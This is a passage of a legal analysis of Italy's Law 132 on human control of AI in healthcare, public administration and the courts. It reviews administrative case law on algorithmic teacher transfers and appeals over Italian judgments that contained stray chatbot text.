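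A court can reach this conclusion without a special statute. Longo describes a Colombian case about a health benefit in which the judge had copied ChatGPT's answers to four legal questions into his reasons. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined this under the right to due process. It allowed judges to use AI as long as it did not replace human judgement, and set twelve conditions, including transparency, verification and human control. Italian judges could have derived a similar rule from Articles 101 and 111 without Law 132.

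The constitutional basis is weaker for public administration. Article 97 requires public offices to be efficient and impartial, but it does not specify who or what must decide. Impartiality might even be a reason to prefer a machine that treats identical applications identically. Other law requires a human more clearly. Law 241 of 1990 requires a named person in charge of each procedure and reasons for each measure, and the administrative courts developed the principle of non-exclusivity. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code includes that principle, allowing automated procedures if a human can check, confirm or reject the result.

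Article 32 of the Constitution protects health as a fundamental right but does not mention doctors. If a program made fewer mistakes than a radiologist, a patient could cite her right to health in favour of using the program. The doctor's role rests on case law and statute. In judgment 282 of 2002, the Constitutional Court struck down a Marche regional law suspending electroconvulsive therapy and lobotomy. It held that legislators cannot normally dictate treatment and that the basic rule is the doctor's autonomy and responsibility, with the patient's consent. Law 219 of 2017 on informed consent also bases the relationship between patient and doctor on the patient's autonomy in deciding and the doctor's professional autonomy and responsibility. Article 348 of the criminal code punishes anyone who practises a regulated profession without the required qualification.

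### The case that the rules are declaratory

Galgani comes closest to this view. She describes Law 132 as wavering between symbolic and regulatory functions and observes that its opening articles tend to duplicate the AI Act. However, she uses the phrase "purely declaratory" for Article 13 on the professions, which requires human intellectual work to prevail over the machine's output but gives no way of measuring which prevails. She finds similar ambiguities in Article 15 but doesn't call it purely declaratory.

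The argument that the rules repeat existing law is most convincing for the courts. Replacing a judge with a machine was already unlawful on 9 October 2025, the day before the rules took effect. The procedural codes already required judges to assess the evidence, so a judge who signed a draft without looking at the evidence breached them. Prosecutors are a partial exception. Article 101 of the Constitution refers to judges, while Article 15 reserves decisions to every magistrato, a term that includes prosecutors, and so makes explicit for them what the Constitution only implies.

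In medicine, the hardest case for the older law is a program that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A medical device certificate shows that a product is safe enough to sell for its intended use, but it does not determine who must take the medical decision in an Italian hospital. A 2013 EU directive on radiation safety already placed X-ray examinations, including the evaluation of their outcome, under a practitioner's clinical responsibility, so Article 7(5) adds little for X-rays. It may add more for tools that use no radiation, such as an app that assesses photographs of moles, because the older rules on professional autonomy are more general there.

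The argument that the rules create no new obligations is weaker. The disclaimer in Article 3(5) concerns AI systems, while the reservations bind the people who use them. These users' duties can exist without a penalty, because a court can annul an unlawful measure even if the law sets no fine.

Critics have a better point when they object that the rules don't define "decision". De Robbio gives an example from mafia trials, where the word of one former member who cooperates with prosecutors is not enough to convict, but a second cooperating witness can corroborate it. A judge might ask a program to read the file, find every defendant whom two such witnesses accuse and write the convictions. Or the judge might ask only for the names and write the convictions personally. De Robbio thinks either course is lawful only if the judge adds reasoning that a reader can follow in the judgment, instead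 of passively copying the result.

This test would give "decision" a usable meaning, but De Robbio points out that the system the Ministry supplies can already write the part of the judgment that simulates such reasoning. He acknowledges that lazy judges could always copy from old judgments, but they at least had to read what they were copying. An appeal court that sees only well-written reasons may be unable to tell whether a judge thought of them.

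### What the Italian rules may add

D'Angiolella argues that Article 15 fills gaps in the AI Act, and Longo identifies the same gaps. The Act does not limit when a judge may base a decision on a system's output. It does not mention fair-trial guarantees, such as the rights of defence, a hearing of both sides and a reasoned judgment. It also contains no express rule that human judgement prevails over algorithmic assistance. On the last point, Longo cites Gallone, who wrote a 2023 book on the *riserva di umanità* in administrative functions.

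Article 15(1) puts the rule that human judgement prevails in an operative provision, while the AI Act has it only in a recital. The article does not fill the other gaps, since it sets no conditions for relying on a machine's output and does not mention the rights of defence or the duty to give reasons. Canzio credits Article 15 with protecting the core of the judicial function, but complains that Parliament gave the government no precise instructions, for the decrees it is to adopt, on how investigators and courts may acquire, use and evaluate AI-generated information.

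D'Angiolella's argument has a further weakness, because she derives the requirement for a human judge from the Constitution. If the Constitution already reserved judgment to a human, Italian judges were never free to delegate it, despite the gaps in the AI Act, and Article 15 filled a gap that existed only in European law.

The three articles reach further than the European rules because they apply whenever AI supports the activity they cover, whatever the system's risk class.

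| Use of AI | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act high-risk duties | Law 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a person's claim for help with rent | Applies if no human really decides | From 2 December 2027 | Article 14 |
| Ranking companies' bids for a public contract | Does not protect companies | None | Article 14 |
| Summarising a case file for a judge | Unlikely if the judge really decides | Depends on Article 6(3) | Article 15 |
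| Reading a hospital scan | Possible if the doctor draws strongly on the result | Normally from 2 August 2028 | Article 7 |

The tender is the clearest case in which both European laws leave a gap, but the public contracts code already required a human contribution there. Business permits may be a better example of something the law newly prohibits. If a town used AI to grant them to companies automatically, no article of the GDPR or the AI Act required an official to decide. Only the administrative courts' general principle prevented this, and Article 14(2) now gives that principle a statutory basis. Because this is an ordinary statute, Parliament can authorise exceptions by passing another one.

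Read strictly, the rules would do far more than restate existing law. Carloni's reading of Article 14 of Law 132 and Grimaldi's of Article 15 would prohibit much of what the AI Act permits. Galgani reports that Palazzo also sees some resistance in the Italian law to using AI to interpret and apply the law. Her own reading is more permissive, and Gustapane and Pappacogli share it. The strict readings are hard to reconcile with Article 1(2) of Law 132, which requires courts to interpret that law in conformity with the AI Act. Under the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it.

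D'Angiolella replies that the AI Act does not harmonise everything and leaves member states room to legislate. Article 26(3) of the Act partly supports her, because it preserves the duties national law places on deployers. A member state could require judges to read the evidence themselves, but a ban on showing them an AI summary would be much harder to defend.

It would also be a problem if the three articles only repeated the AI Act. In 1973, in a case against Italy about premiums for slaughtering cows (39/72), the Court of Justice objected to national provisions that reproduced EU regulations, because they left people unsure which law they were applying. An Italian court therefore has a reason to read the articles as rules about the duties of doctors, officials and magistrates, which the AI Act leaves largely to national law.

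On that reading, a lawyer can cite one sentence of Law 132 instead of building an argument from the Constitution, the codes and earlier rulings. This makes a complaint easier to draft but may not change the result. Under Article 21-octies of Law 241, a court does not annul a measure for a procedural defect if the law left the office no choice and the content plainly could not have been different. If the woman's income really was above the limit for help with rent, and the court treated the official's failure to check as a procedural defect, the refusal would stand. If the software had counted the loan wrongly, she could win on that mistake without citing Article 14. Article 14 is more likely to change the result where the official had a real choice, such as whether to accept a late application, and let the program make it.

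## What administrative courts did with decisions made by algorithm

Years before Article 14(2) of Law 132, Italian administrative courts ruled on public decisions that software had made and no official had looked at. Schoolteachers brought most of the leading cases. Law 107 of 2015 authorised the education ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts across the country, and a national round of transfers followed in 2016. The ministry used software to assign posts in both the hiring and the transfers.

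### What happened to the teachers

Under Law 107, each candidate ranked all the Italian provinces by preference. Candidates qualified to teach pupils with disabilities also stated whether they preferred "support" posts, which involve teaching those pupils, or ordinary ones. To place a candidate, the ministry had to go down her list of provinces and, within each, follow her preference for the type of post. Teachers with higher scores had priority.

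In September 2015, a group of upper-secondary teachers on the Bari ranking list received offers of lower-secondary posts, which software had assigned to them, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, colleagues with lower scores got upper-secondary posts in their own subjects and in their home province. The Bari teachers asked the courts for posts that matched their experience and score, according to the Council of State's judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019.

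The ministry's phased hiring could also have caused the problem, without any programming error. The Bari teachers were in phase B, which filled existing vacancies. Phase C then filled additional posts created to widen what schools could offer. A teacher with 90 points might want Bari but get a post in Milan in September because it is the only vacancy left for her. In November a new post could open in Bari and go to a colleague with 60 points. The program would have followed its instructions at every step and still produced an absurd result. Nobody outside the ministry could tell whether the fault lay in the instructions or in the code.

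The 2016 transfers, made under ministerial order 241 of 8 April, covered moves between areas and between types of post (Sola 2020, *La giurisprudenza e la sfida dell'utilizzo di algoritmi nel procedimento amministrativo*). This time, teachers hired in phase C complained that the software had sent them far from home although posts were free in provinces they had asked for. They sought to have the whole procedure annulled. Some also objected that the rules tied support teachers to support posts for five years, which kept them from applying for ordinary ones (Council of State, judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019).

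On 15 September 2016 the ministry refused to disclose the algorithm to the teachers' union Gilda-Unams. The union challenged the refusal before the regional administrative court for Lazio (TAR Lazio), which ruled in its favour in 2017. Experts then analysed the software. A provincial coordinator of the union told the local news site Molise Tabloid that parts of the code were missing and that the ministry had used two programming languages for different phases of the transfers. He concluded that the program could never have worked properly.

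Some teachers went instead to the ordinary courts, which hear most disputes about public employment. In a Bari case published in the law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), the court upheld the claim of a teacher who proved that she had taken part in the 2016 transfers, what her score was and where the ministry had sent her. Unidprofessional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*, a short online summary, reports that the Court of Cassation was less sympathetic to one common complaint, holding that the transfer rules could lawfully give weight to a criterion other than score. If so, some results that looked like malfunctions may have followed from choices people had lawfully made.

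### The Lazio court rejects the "impersonal algorithm"

TAR Lazio dismissed the Bari teachers' hiring case in December 2016. But in judgment 9224 of 2018, on the transfers, it held that no real administrative activity had taken place, because the ministry had handed the entire procedure to an "impersonal algorithm".

The court reasoned that an office may not leave a procedure, however large or complicated, to a mechanism that cannot assess individual cases. Law 241 of 1990, the general law on administrative procedure, entitles people to take part in a procedure and see the documents, and the court thought a program could not secure those rights even if it accounted for every score and personal circumstance. The court also objected that the transfers came without reasons. A teacher could not see why she had been sent to a given province, and a judge could not check the decision afterwards,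 which weakened her constitutional right to defend herself in court.

If the ministry explained its program well, the complaint about missing reasons would disappear, but the other objections would remain because they concern the absence of a human being. In these transfer cases, the court treated the lack of human judgement as itself a reason to annul. On 27 May 2019 it repeated the whole passage in judgment 6606 and annulled another group of transfers. La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019) reproduces that ruling, with an editorial note that the Council of State had taken a partly different view seven weeks earlier.

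### The Council of State accepts algorithms on conditions

The Council of State found for the teachers in both the hiring case and the transfer case, but it accepted that software could take administrative decisions. In judgment 2270 it held that courts should in principle encourage a computer procedure that leads directly to the final decision, provided the task is repetitive, the data are certain and the office has no discretion. Such a procedure is faster and shuts out negligent or dishonest officials. The judges regarded sorting of this kind without human intervention as a proper application of the duty of good administration in Article 97 of the Constitution.

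The administrative courts looked for human involvement before and after the automated decision, rather than in the decision itself. People write the rule that the program applies, so the office must weigh the competing interests beforehand, provide for even unlikely cases, and keep testing and updating the program. It can't leave discretion to the software. After the decision, an administrative court must be able to examine the data, the program and the reasonableness of the rule, so a judge might be the first person to assess a teacher's individual position.

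In Judgment 8472, eight months later, the Council let offices use algorithms more widely, as it saw no reason in principle to confine them to decisions without discretion. But it also set stricter conditions, requiring the competent authority to be able to verify the logic and lawfulness of the result. It declined to apply every detail of Law 241 to automated procedures, since Parliament had written that law before the technology existed, and it criticised the lower court's references to Orwell.

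Simonetti, a section president at the Council of State, describes the two rulings in *Brevi note sul possibile uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nel processo amministrativo* as open to new technology while protecting knowability, human oversight and non-discrimination. His description fits judgment 8472 better than judgment 2270, which protected knowability and judicial review but did not require an official to oversee each result.

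### How the three conditions worked in practice

Judgment 8472 drew three principles from European data protection law. One of them, knowability, gives people the right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The office must be able to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it uses and how it prioritizes them. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. A software company can't refuse disclosure on grounds of confidentiality, because it accepts the required transparency when it supplies a tool for exercising public power.

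This condition decided the teachers' cases. In judgment 2270 the Council held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts. It also found that the results appeared to conflict with Law 107's rule on following each candidate's preferences. In the case that led to judgment 8472, the ministry argued that the algorithm simply put its own directives into mathematical form. The Council replied that an office has to prove this, at least by setting out the instructions it gave and how the program carried them out. Knowability therefore requires more than access to the source code, which the union had fought for.

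Non-exclusivity means that the decision process must include a person who can check, validate or reject the automated result. The Council derived this requirement from Article 22 of the GDPR and also cited *Loomis*, an American case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let a sentencing judge consider a computer-generated risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. In the transfer case, however, the Council did not examine whether any official had checked a transfer, or how many checks would have been enough. The lower court had objected to the absence of human involvement, but the Council upheld the result "with different reasoning", based on the lack of transparency.

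The principle of non-discrimination requires the office to correct inaccurate data and prevent the algorithm from treating people unequally because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or health. The Council did not identify a discriminatory input in the transfer software. It upheld the complaint about support teachers because other teachers had been exempted from a comparable restriction. That inequality came from the transfer rules, and would have occurred even if a clerk had applied them by hand.

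As a practical remedy, the Council ordered the ministry in August 2017, while the hiring case was pending, to look again for suitable local posts, "beyond computer automatisms". By the 2018–2019 school year, about three years after the first offers, the Bari teachers were working in upper-secondary schools. The ministry was able to place them once a person looked for posts, but by then it was dealing with a small group of claimants instead of thousands of applicants.

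The Council repeated the conditions in later cases. Ragone (2026), in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*, reads judgments 881 of 2020 and 1206 of 2021 as strengthening the requirements of comprehensibility and human contribution. In 2022 the administrative court for Campania added that using an algorithm may not weaken the duty to give reasons or people's right to take part. Judgment 5117 of 2023 confirmed that the principles applied outside education. Ragone concedes that readers partly construct the unity of this case law afterwards, since the courts were deciding different disputes.

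He also thinks the rulings tend to hold that some decisions cannot be handed to a machine, whatever the safeguards. But the Council's reasoning is more permissive, since Judgment 8472 allows algorithms even in discretionary decisions. The ministry lost because it could not explain its program.

### Article 30 of the contracts code compared with Article 14

In 2023 non-exclusivity became part of a statute. Article 30 of the public contracts code, Legislative Decree 36/2023, directs contracting authorities to automate their work where possible, using AI among other tools. It also requires automated decisions to include a human contribution "able to check, validate or reject" the result. This wording comes almost word for word from judgment 8472 of the Council of State, which drafted the code at the government's request.

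ANCI Marche (2026), the regional association of municipalities, reproduces Article 30 in full in slides on AI in public administration. The article gives businesses the same right to knowability that judgment 8472 set out. Authorities must secure access to the source code when they buy or develop a system, and publish a list of the tools they use. They must also take measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors.

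In judgment 4857 of 4 June 2025, Ragone reports, the Council of State distinguished decisions made by an algorithm from those in which an algorithm only supports an official. The guarantees of transparency and non-exclusivity, and the related judicial review under Article 30, apply only to decisions made by an algorithm. When the algorithm only provides support, a human authority makes the decision and uses the program as one of its means of inquiry.

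That distinction works well for a program that adds up a panel's marks, but less well for one that proposes marks the panel then adopts without discussion. An authority will naturally describe the second kind as support. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score rather than at how the score was described.

Article 14 of Law 132, by contrast, allows AI in public decisions only as an instrument and support. Its duties of knowability and traceability therefore apply to exactly the uses that judgment 4857 leaves outside Article 30.

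| | Article 30, contracts code | Article 14, Law 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Businesses, in public contract procedures | People affected by an office's use of AI |
| Technology covered | Automation of any kind, including AI | AI systems only |
| Information | Existence and logic of the automated process; published list of tools | How the AI works and where the office used it |
| Human role | A contribution able to check, validate or reject the result | The person keeps autonomy and the power to decide, and is solely responsible |
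| Program that only supports an official | Outside the guarantees, under judgment 4857 | Covered |

Article 30 gives more protection to a company excluded from a tender by an automated decision. Suppose a program wrongly classifies a safety certificate as expired and the authority automatically sends out the exclusion. The company can ask how the program checks certificates and who could have overturned the result. If nobody could, the authority has breached an express condition of the article, and the company doesn't first have to prove that the program meets the legal definition of AI.

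Outside public contracts, or where an official used AI before deciding, Article 14 is the better text to cite. Its wording on the human role is also stronger in principle, since a person who keeps the power to decide does more than make a "contribution". But it provides no test, whereas "able to reject" directs a court to facts it can investigate, such as whether the official had access to the file and permission to change the answer.

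Both articles protect the human's ability to intervene, but neither expressly requires proof that she used it. An official who could have reopened the file but signed without reading it arguably satisfies Article 30. Ragone proposes a stricter standard, under which a decision is human only if the person understood the system's limits, judged its output critically for the particular case, could really depart from it, and takes legal responsibility. An official who signed without reading the file would fail the first two requirements, but they are Ragone's proposal and do not appear in Article 14.

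### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Council of State's recent rulings mostly follow its earlier ones. In judgment 2737 of 1 April 2025, it again accepted algorithmic tools and required that the decision remain attributable to a human authority, even where an office must act quickly to carry out Italy's EU-funded recovery plan. Judgment 4929 of 4 June 2025 concerned the duty to give reasons and access to documents. According to Ragone, the Council held that an office must keep its decision understandable and open to challenge, and cannot refuse access because its automated system makes disclosure technically difficult. A claimant can rely on that reasoning without proving that no human took part in the decision.

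A case from the Marche shows how hard it is to challenge a decision directly for lacking human involvement. An authority judged a company unreliable and excluded it from a procedure. The company challenged the exclusion, arguing that the report behind it was so illogical and generic that it must have been written with undeclared and unchecked AI, in breach of the *riserva di umanità* in Article 30. In judgment 758 of 2026, the regional court found for the authority. According to ANCI Marche's summary of the ruling, the company had not proved that the authority used AI, and any use would have amounted to mere research.

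Assessing whether a business is reliable takes judgement, so a human's contribution mattered in this case. The company's only evidence was the style of the report. The traceability duty in Article 14(1) would help in such a case only if the office had kept a record of its AI use.

In judgment 1895 of 2026, TAR Lazio held that an office may not omit the *riserva di umanità* from an automated procedure, the firmest statement of the principle so far. The court based the requirement of human control on Articles 3, 24 and 97 of the Constitution, which protect equality, the right of defence and good administration, and on Law 241 and the 2005 code of digital administration. Ragone adds that the court used the AI Act as a guide to how Italian law should develop. The same section of the court had rejected the "impersonal algorithm" in 2019.

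All the national laws in that list are older than Law 132, so the court could require human control without relying on Article 14. This supports the view that Article 14(2) restates an existing principle, but does not prove it. Italian courts normally judge a measure by the law in force when the office adopted it, and Article 14 does not apply to measures from before 10 October 2025. Only cases about later measures will show whether judges read "autonomy and decision-making power" as requiring more than the old formula did.

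If a court finds that an office left humans out of a decision entirely, it annuls the decision. ANCI Marche's slides describe a measure adopted without the required human role as *annullabile*, meaning that it stays valid until someone successfully challenges it. The ordinary time limit to bring a case is 60 days, or 30 for public contracts, so a person who learns about the software too late may be unable to challenge the decision even with a good argument.

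### Contested acts and fixed rules

These rulings cannot show how often Italian offices leave decisions to algorithms. They omit teachers who disliked their new post but could not afford a lawyer, and teachers who got the post they wanted through a program that nobody understood. The cases also come disproportionately from schools and public tenders, where losers can compare themselves with named competitors, which people refused a benefit usually cannot do.

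The technology in the leading cases was simpler than much of what people now call AI. Judgment 2270 defines an algorithm as an ordered sequence of calculations, and the hiring software was meant to apply criteria that Parliament and the ministry had already fixed. A court could compare the result with the rule about preferences and see that something was wrong. The judges mentioned deep learning only in passing, saying that an office using it would need to keep testing and improving the algorithm. In deep learning, a system learns patterns from examples.

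An office that uses a learned model may be unable to translate the formula into a legal rule, because nobody wrote one. It can describe the training data and the error rate, but these don't explain why one applicant ranked below another. Ragone notes that this problem remains open. The problem also makes non-exclusivity harder to satisfy in substance, since an official who can't find out why the program ranked an applicant low has little basis for rejecting the ranking unless she reassesses the application from the beginning.

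## Judgments that turned out to contain chatbot text

Judges have come under the same suspicion as the education ministry. In 2025 and 2026, lawyers and journalists pointed to Italian judgments that contained wrong precedents or stray chatbot sentences. Three cases, from Turin, Palermo and Oristano, received the most attention. The Oristano case is the only one in which a higher court considered whether a judge had delegated decisions that Article 15(1) of Law 132 reserves to magistrates.

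### Turin: wrong precedents and an unproven suspicion

The Turin Court of Appeal had upheld a conviction for tax fraud involving invoices for transactions that never took place. In judgment 25455 of 2025, the Court of Cassation found that the Turin judges had cited principles it had never laid down and rulings with incorrect numbers. Il Dubbio's *Precedenti inventati in sentenza* reproduces the passage. The Turin judges thought the offence was complete once the invoice entered the company's accounts, but it is complete only when the tax return is filed. They also did not properly address a defence argument that one invoice, dated 18 December 2014, entered the accounts only the following year. This left it unclear which tax return was fraudulent.

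The newspaper la Repubblica reported that the Court had annulled a judgment that cited "non-existent" precedents, and mentioned suspicions of AI. The passage from the ruling is worded more mildly. Such errors can also occur without AI, since a judge can easily get a number wrong when copying a citation from an old file, and lawyers misstated principles long before chatbots existed.

The Turin judges are not known to have used AI. Il Dubbio reports that people in local legal circles suspect they did, but that there was no official confirmation. In October 2025 a source at the CSM told Il Giornale that the council had received nothing about the case. According to the newspaper, the prosecutor general at the Court of Cassation would need proof before bringing a disciplinary charge. Enrico Costa, a member of parliament, asked the justice minister whether he would start disciplinary proceedings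 himself.

The Court objected to the judgment because it contained an error of law and gave inadequate reasons. Both defects would have counted against the judgment whether a person or a program had written it.

### Palermo: text "ready to be inserted"

Palermo's first-instance tax court almost certainly used AI to prepare judgment 981/2026, filed on 17 February 2026. The judgment rejected a challenge to a notice of *fermo amministrativo*, a block that the tax collector can place on a debtor's vehicle. A message beginning "Perfect" appeared between the facts and the reasons. It listed edits to the text, such as removing duplications and merging repetitive passages, and described the result as "ready to be inserted in the judgment".

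A lawyer writing in the newspaper Domani argues that the message proves nobody reread the text. He asks how far a judgment remains human, as Law 132 requires, if its judges missed something so conspicuous. But he also points out that the message described the final part as consistent with the ruling on costs, under which each side paid its own. Someone had apparently settled the outcome before the chatbot tidied the draft, so the judges may have decided everything themselves and only failed to proofread the text.

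This inference is reasonable, though the draft that the chatbot tidied could have come from an earlier chatbot session. Domani's commentator also found typing errors, a confusing account of the tax bills and passages in which one party's position seems to merge with the court's findings. Those passages are more troubling than the stray message, because readers who can't tell whether a sentence states the taxpayer's claim or the court's conclusion can't tell whether the court assessed that claim.

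Neither Domani nor Il Riformista's *Anche i magistrati scrivono le sentenze con l’IA* mentions an appeal. According to Il Riformista, the case resurfaced only at the end of September, after the ordinary six-month limit for appeals had run out, even allowing for the courts' August break.

### Oristano: which judge, and what kind of ruling

A company that lost a civil case in Oristano, Sardinia, found part of a chatbot's reply in the judgment's reasoning. The passage began "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment", followed by a promise of a technically solid text that would fit the approach the user wanted to take. The company challenged the judgment before the Cagliari Court of Appeal and lost in July 2026.

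Press reports differ on who wrote the Oristano judgment. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*, a Polish report based on the Rome daily Il Messaggero, attributes it to a justice of the peace. *L’AI indossa la toga*, in the Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda, and a report in the newspaper Libero attribute it to the Tribunal of Oristano. The judgment almost certainly came from the tribunal, because the Court of Appeal hears appeals against tribunals, while appeals against a justice of the peace go to a tribunal. L'Unione Sarda also names the three appeal judges. Honorary judges sometimes sit in tribunals, which may explain the confusion.

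It is less clear whether the Cagliari ruling was an order or a judgment. The *Associazione nazionale forense* (ANF), a national lawyers' association, calls it an *ordinanza* (order) in a statement quoted by the news agency Dire. The ANF was commenting on the ruling itself, so its description deserves more weight than the looser terms in the newspapers. However, Italian appeal courts normally close a civil appeal with a judgment and use orders for interim questions, such as whether to suspend the lower court's ruling while the appeal continues.

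The reports suggest that the Cagliari order was a final ruling. If it only refused a suspension, its remarks about AI were provisional. Dire states that the court rejected the appeal, and L'Unione Sarda states that it confirmed the verdict. TVN24 reports that the company has taken the case to the Court of Cassation, which it could not do against a refusal to suspend. The order is therefore best described as rejecting the appeal, though there is some doubt about whether it ended the case in Cagliari.

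The company's lawyers intend to argue before the Court of Cassation that the Oristano judge made a gross error by pasting part of a chatbot conversation into the judgment. As of early December 2026, no decision on that appeal was publicly known.

In a dispute with the Metropolitan City of Catania, the losing parties asked the Court of Cassation to refer the dangers of AI drafting to its United Sections, the enlarged panel that settles important points of law. According to Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi*, the Court's order 27957 of 28 October 2026 only postponed the case so that the judges could join it with a related appeal. The Court did not find that any judge had used AI and took no position on whether judges may draft with it. One of the two judgments in the Catania dispute dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

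### The reasoning of the Cagliari court

The Cagliari judges accepted that someone had evidently used generative AI to draft the Oristano judgment. In their view, this did not show that the judge had delegated the work of interpreting, assessing or deciding to the algorithm.

Their argument follows the structure of Article 15(1), which presupposes that courts use AI. A judge breaks the rule by handing over one of the reserved decisions, not simply by using a chatbot. The stray sentence proved only that the judge had used one for drafting.

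This reasoning is logically sound. A judge who had studied the file for a week and wanted help with the wording could have left the same chatbot sentence in the judgment as one who had uploaded the file and accepted the output. The reference to the approach the user wanted to take suggests that the judge had one, but this is weak evidence because chatbots produce such obliging phrases even when the user has given them very little.

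An older ruling also favours the Cagliari court. In judgment 642 of 2015, the United Sections held that a civil or tax judgment is not void merely because it copies a party's brief, even if the judge adds nothing, as long as the reasons are clear, complete and attributable to the court. If a judge may copy from someone with an interest in the result, it is hard to argue that copying from a chatbot always makes a judgment void. However, it helps the company that neither side in Oristano saw the chatbot's paragraph until it was part of the judgment, whereas the opposing side can read a brief and answer it before the judge decides.

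The ruling implies that real delegation would breach Article 15, so a party can at least invoke the article on appeal. The court used a substantive idea of a decision, as the EU Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*, asking who had done the interpreting and assessing. But it left the company to prove that the judge had not done this work, which in practice brings the result close to the formal view.

### What could prove delegation

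In Italian civil cases, a party who relies on a fact normally has to prove it, under Article 2697 of the civil code, so an appellant who claims that the judge delegated the decision must prove that. A court could try to reverse the burden of proof once chatbot text turns up in a judgment, but nobody in the appeal would be able to meet it, because the judge is not a party and the side that won does not know how the judge wrote the reasons. Reversing the burden would in effect annul every judgment with a stray chatbot phrase, which would harm a winner who had done nothing wrong.

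| Possible evidence | What it could show | Can the losing party get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text left in the judgment | Someone used AI and did not reread the result | Yes, from the judgment |
| False or irrelevant precedents | Nobody checked the sources | Yes, by looking them up |
| Invented facts, or important evidence that the reasons ignore | The judge may not have assessed the evidence | Yes, by comparing the judgment with the file |
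| Times at which the judge opened the file and signed | Whether the judge had time to read it | Doubtful, since the court system holds the data |
| Prompts and earlier drafts | What the judge asked the program to do | Only if someone kept them and discloses them |

The prompts would be the best evidence of whether the judge made the decision herself. If she had written "reject the claim because the contract ended in March", the record would largely clear her. If she had uploaded the file, asked who should win and signed the answer ten minutes later, that would come close to proving that she had delegated the decision. Article 15 does not require judges to keep a record of their prompts. The CSM updated its recommendations on AI on 22 July 2026, according to *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (2026), but a party cannot enforce them as law. A judge with a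 private chatbot account may hold the only copy of the conversation and can delete it.

The AI Act's duty to keep logs will help only partly once it applies. It covers high-risk systems that the court itself uses, so it probably would not cover a judge's private account. The court must keep logs for at least six months, which is no longer than the ordinary time limit for a civil appeal, so it could lawfully delete a log before the appeal judges asked for it.

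An appellant who does not have the prompts has to prove chatbot use from clues. Article 2729 of the civil code allows a court to infer a fact from clues that are serious, precise and consistent with one another. According to press reports, the Cagliari ruling dealt with a single clue. An appellant would have a much stronger argument if, besides that clue, the judgment under appeal cited nonexistent rulings and ignored the only expert report in the file.

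However, the appellant would hardly need to mention AI in an ordinary appeal if she had such good clues, because an Italian court of appeal can reassess the evidence on the points she raises and replace the first judge's reasons with its own. A separate complaint that the judge delegated the decision to AI would matter more before the Court of Cassation, which does not reopen the facts.

Studio Cataldi names revocation, an appeal for error of law, and a complaint that the reasoning is only apparent as existing remedies for a defective judgment. Reasoning is only apparent when a reader can't follow from it how the court reached its result. According to AteneoWeb's *Motivazione della sentenza* (2025), the Court of Cassation reaffirmed in order 24296 of 2025 that such a judgment breaches the constitutional duty to give reasons. This complaint suits a judgment with a few vague lines of reasoning,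 but it is much less useful against the simulated reasoning that worries De Robbio.

Stray chatbot text is also a poor way to find judges who delegate their decisions. It can expose a judge who decided the case herself and used a chatbot only to tidy a paragraph, but miss one who left the whole decision to a chatbot and deleted its opening line. Il Riformista asks how many other judgments were produced in the same way without leaving traces. Nobody can tell from the known cases, which came to light only because somebody forgot to delete a sentence.

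### Writing the reasons and deciding the case

The Cagliari ruling depends on a distinction between deciding a case and explaining the decision in writing. The legal website Salvis Juribus, quoted by La Verità, defends it by arguing that asking a system to express an existing conclusion more clearly is different from asking it who is right. Francesco Petrelli, president of the association of Italian criminal lawyers' chambers, told Libero that the Cagliari court found no nullity because the judge had used AI only for the written reasons.

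Italian procedure partly supports the distinction between deciding a case and writing the reasons. In a criminal trial, the judge reads out the verdict in court and can file the reasons weeks later. A chatbot that drafted those reasons could not have produced the verdict, because the judge had already announced it. When a panel hears a case, its members vote and one of them then writes the reasons, so the other judges already sign reasons they did not write.

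Massimo Orlando, president of the Cagliari Court of Appeal, compares AI to a human assistant whose preparatory work the judge must examine critically. Luigi Patronaggio, the district's prosecutor general, expressly lists preparing drafts among the permitted uses. Both were speaking to L'Unione Sarda.

Matteo Pinna, president of the Cagliari bar, told the same newspaper that the reasons are the "untouchable place" in which judges show that they have understood. He argues that judges who delegate them will not notice if the argument fails. Writing the reasons is part of how a judge tests a decision. A judge who has provisionally decided for the builder in the leaking roof case may discover while writing them that the builder's expert never went up on the roof. A chatbot will usually produce a convincing paragraph for whichever side it is asked to favour.

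A judge who chooses the winner hasn't made every decision in the judgment. Suppose she tells the program only that the builder wins. The program's draft might rest on the owner's late complaint, on the greater credibility of the builder's expert, or on a storm that would have damaged any roof. Each ground requires different findings about the evidence, and those findings are also reserved to the judge. If she adopted the program's ground without going back to the case file, she delegated the assessment of the evidence even though she picked the winner.

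The owner would also be harmed in practice, because he relies on the reasons to decide what to challenge on appeal. If they are not the judge's own, he will spend the appeal disputing a ground that played no part in her decision.

The distinction therefore works where the judge has already found the facts and chosen the grounds, and needs help only with the wording. The Palermo message fits this description fairly well, since it referred to reorganising an existing text. The Oristano message promised to *build* a paragraph of reasons, which could mean writing out grounds the judge had dictated or finding grounds for a result. The Cagliari court treated both as drafting help unless the appellant proved otherwise.

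Petrelli also objects that judges must be able to check the criteria by which they assess a case, while an algorithm's results are opaque. This is a serious objection to relying on a program's assessment of a witness. It has less force against a drafted paragraph if the judge checks every sentence against the file. Leonardo Filippi, a former professor of criminal procedure, would avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the courts altogether, which goes further than Article 15.

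### The lawyers' complaint of a double standard

The ANF called the Cagliari ruling "blatantly contradictory". Its secretary general, Giampaolo Di Marco, said that courts had censured lawyers for using AI in similar circumstances and had even held that they should pay for abusive litigation. He argued that, by the same logic, lawyers would be entitled to censure the judges.

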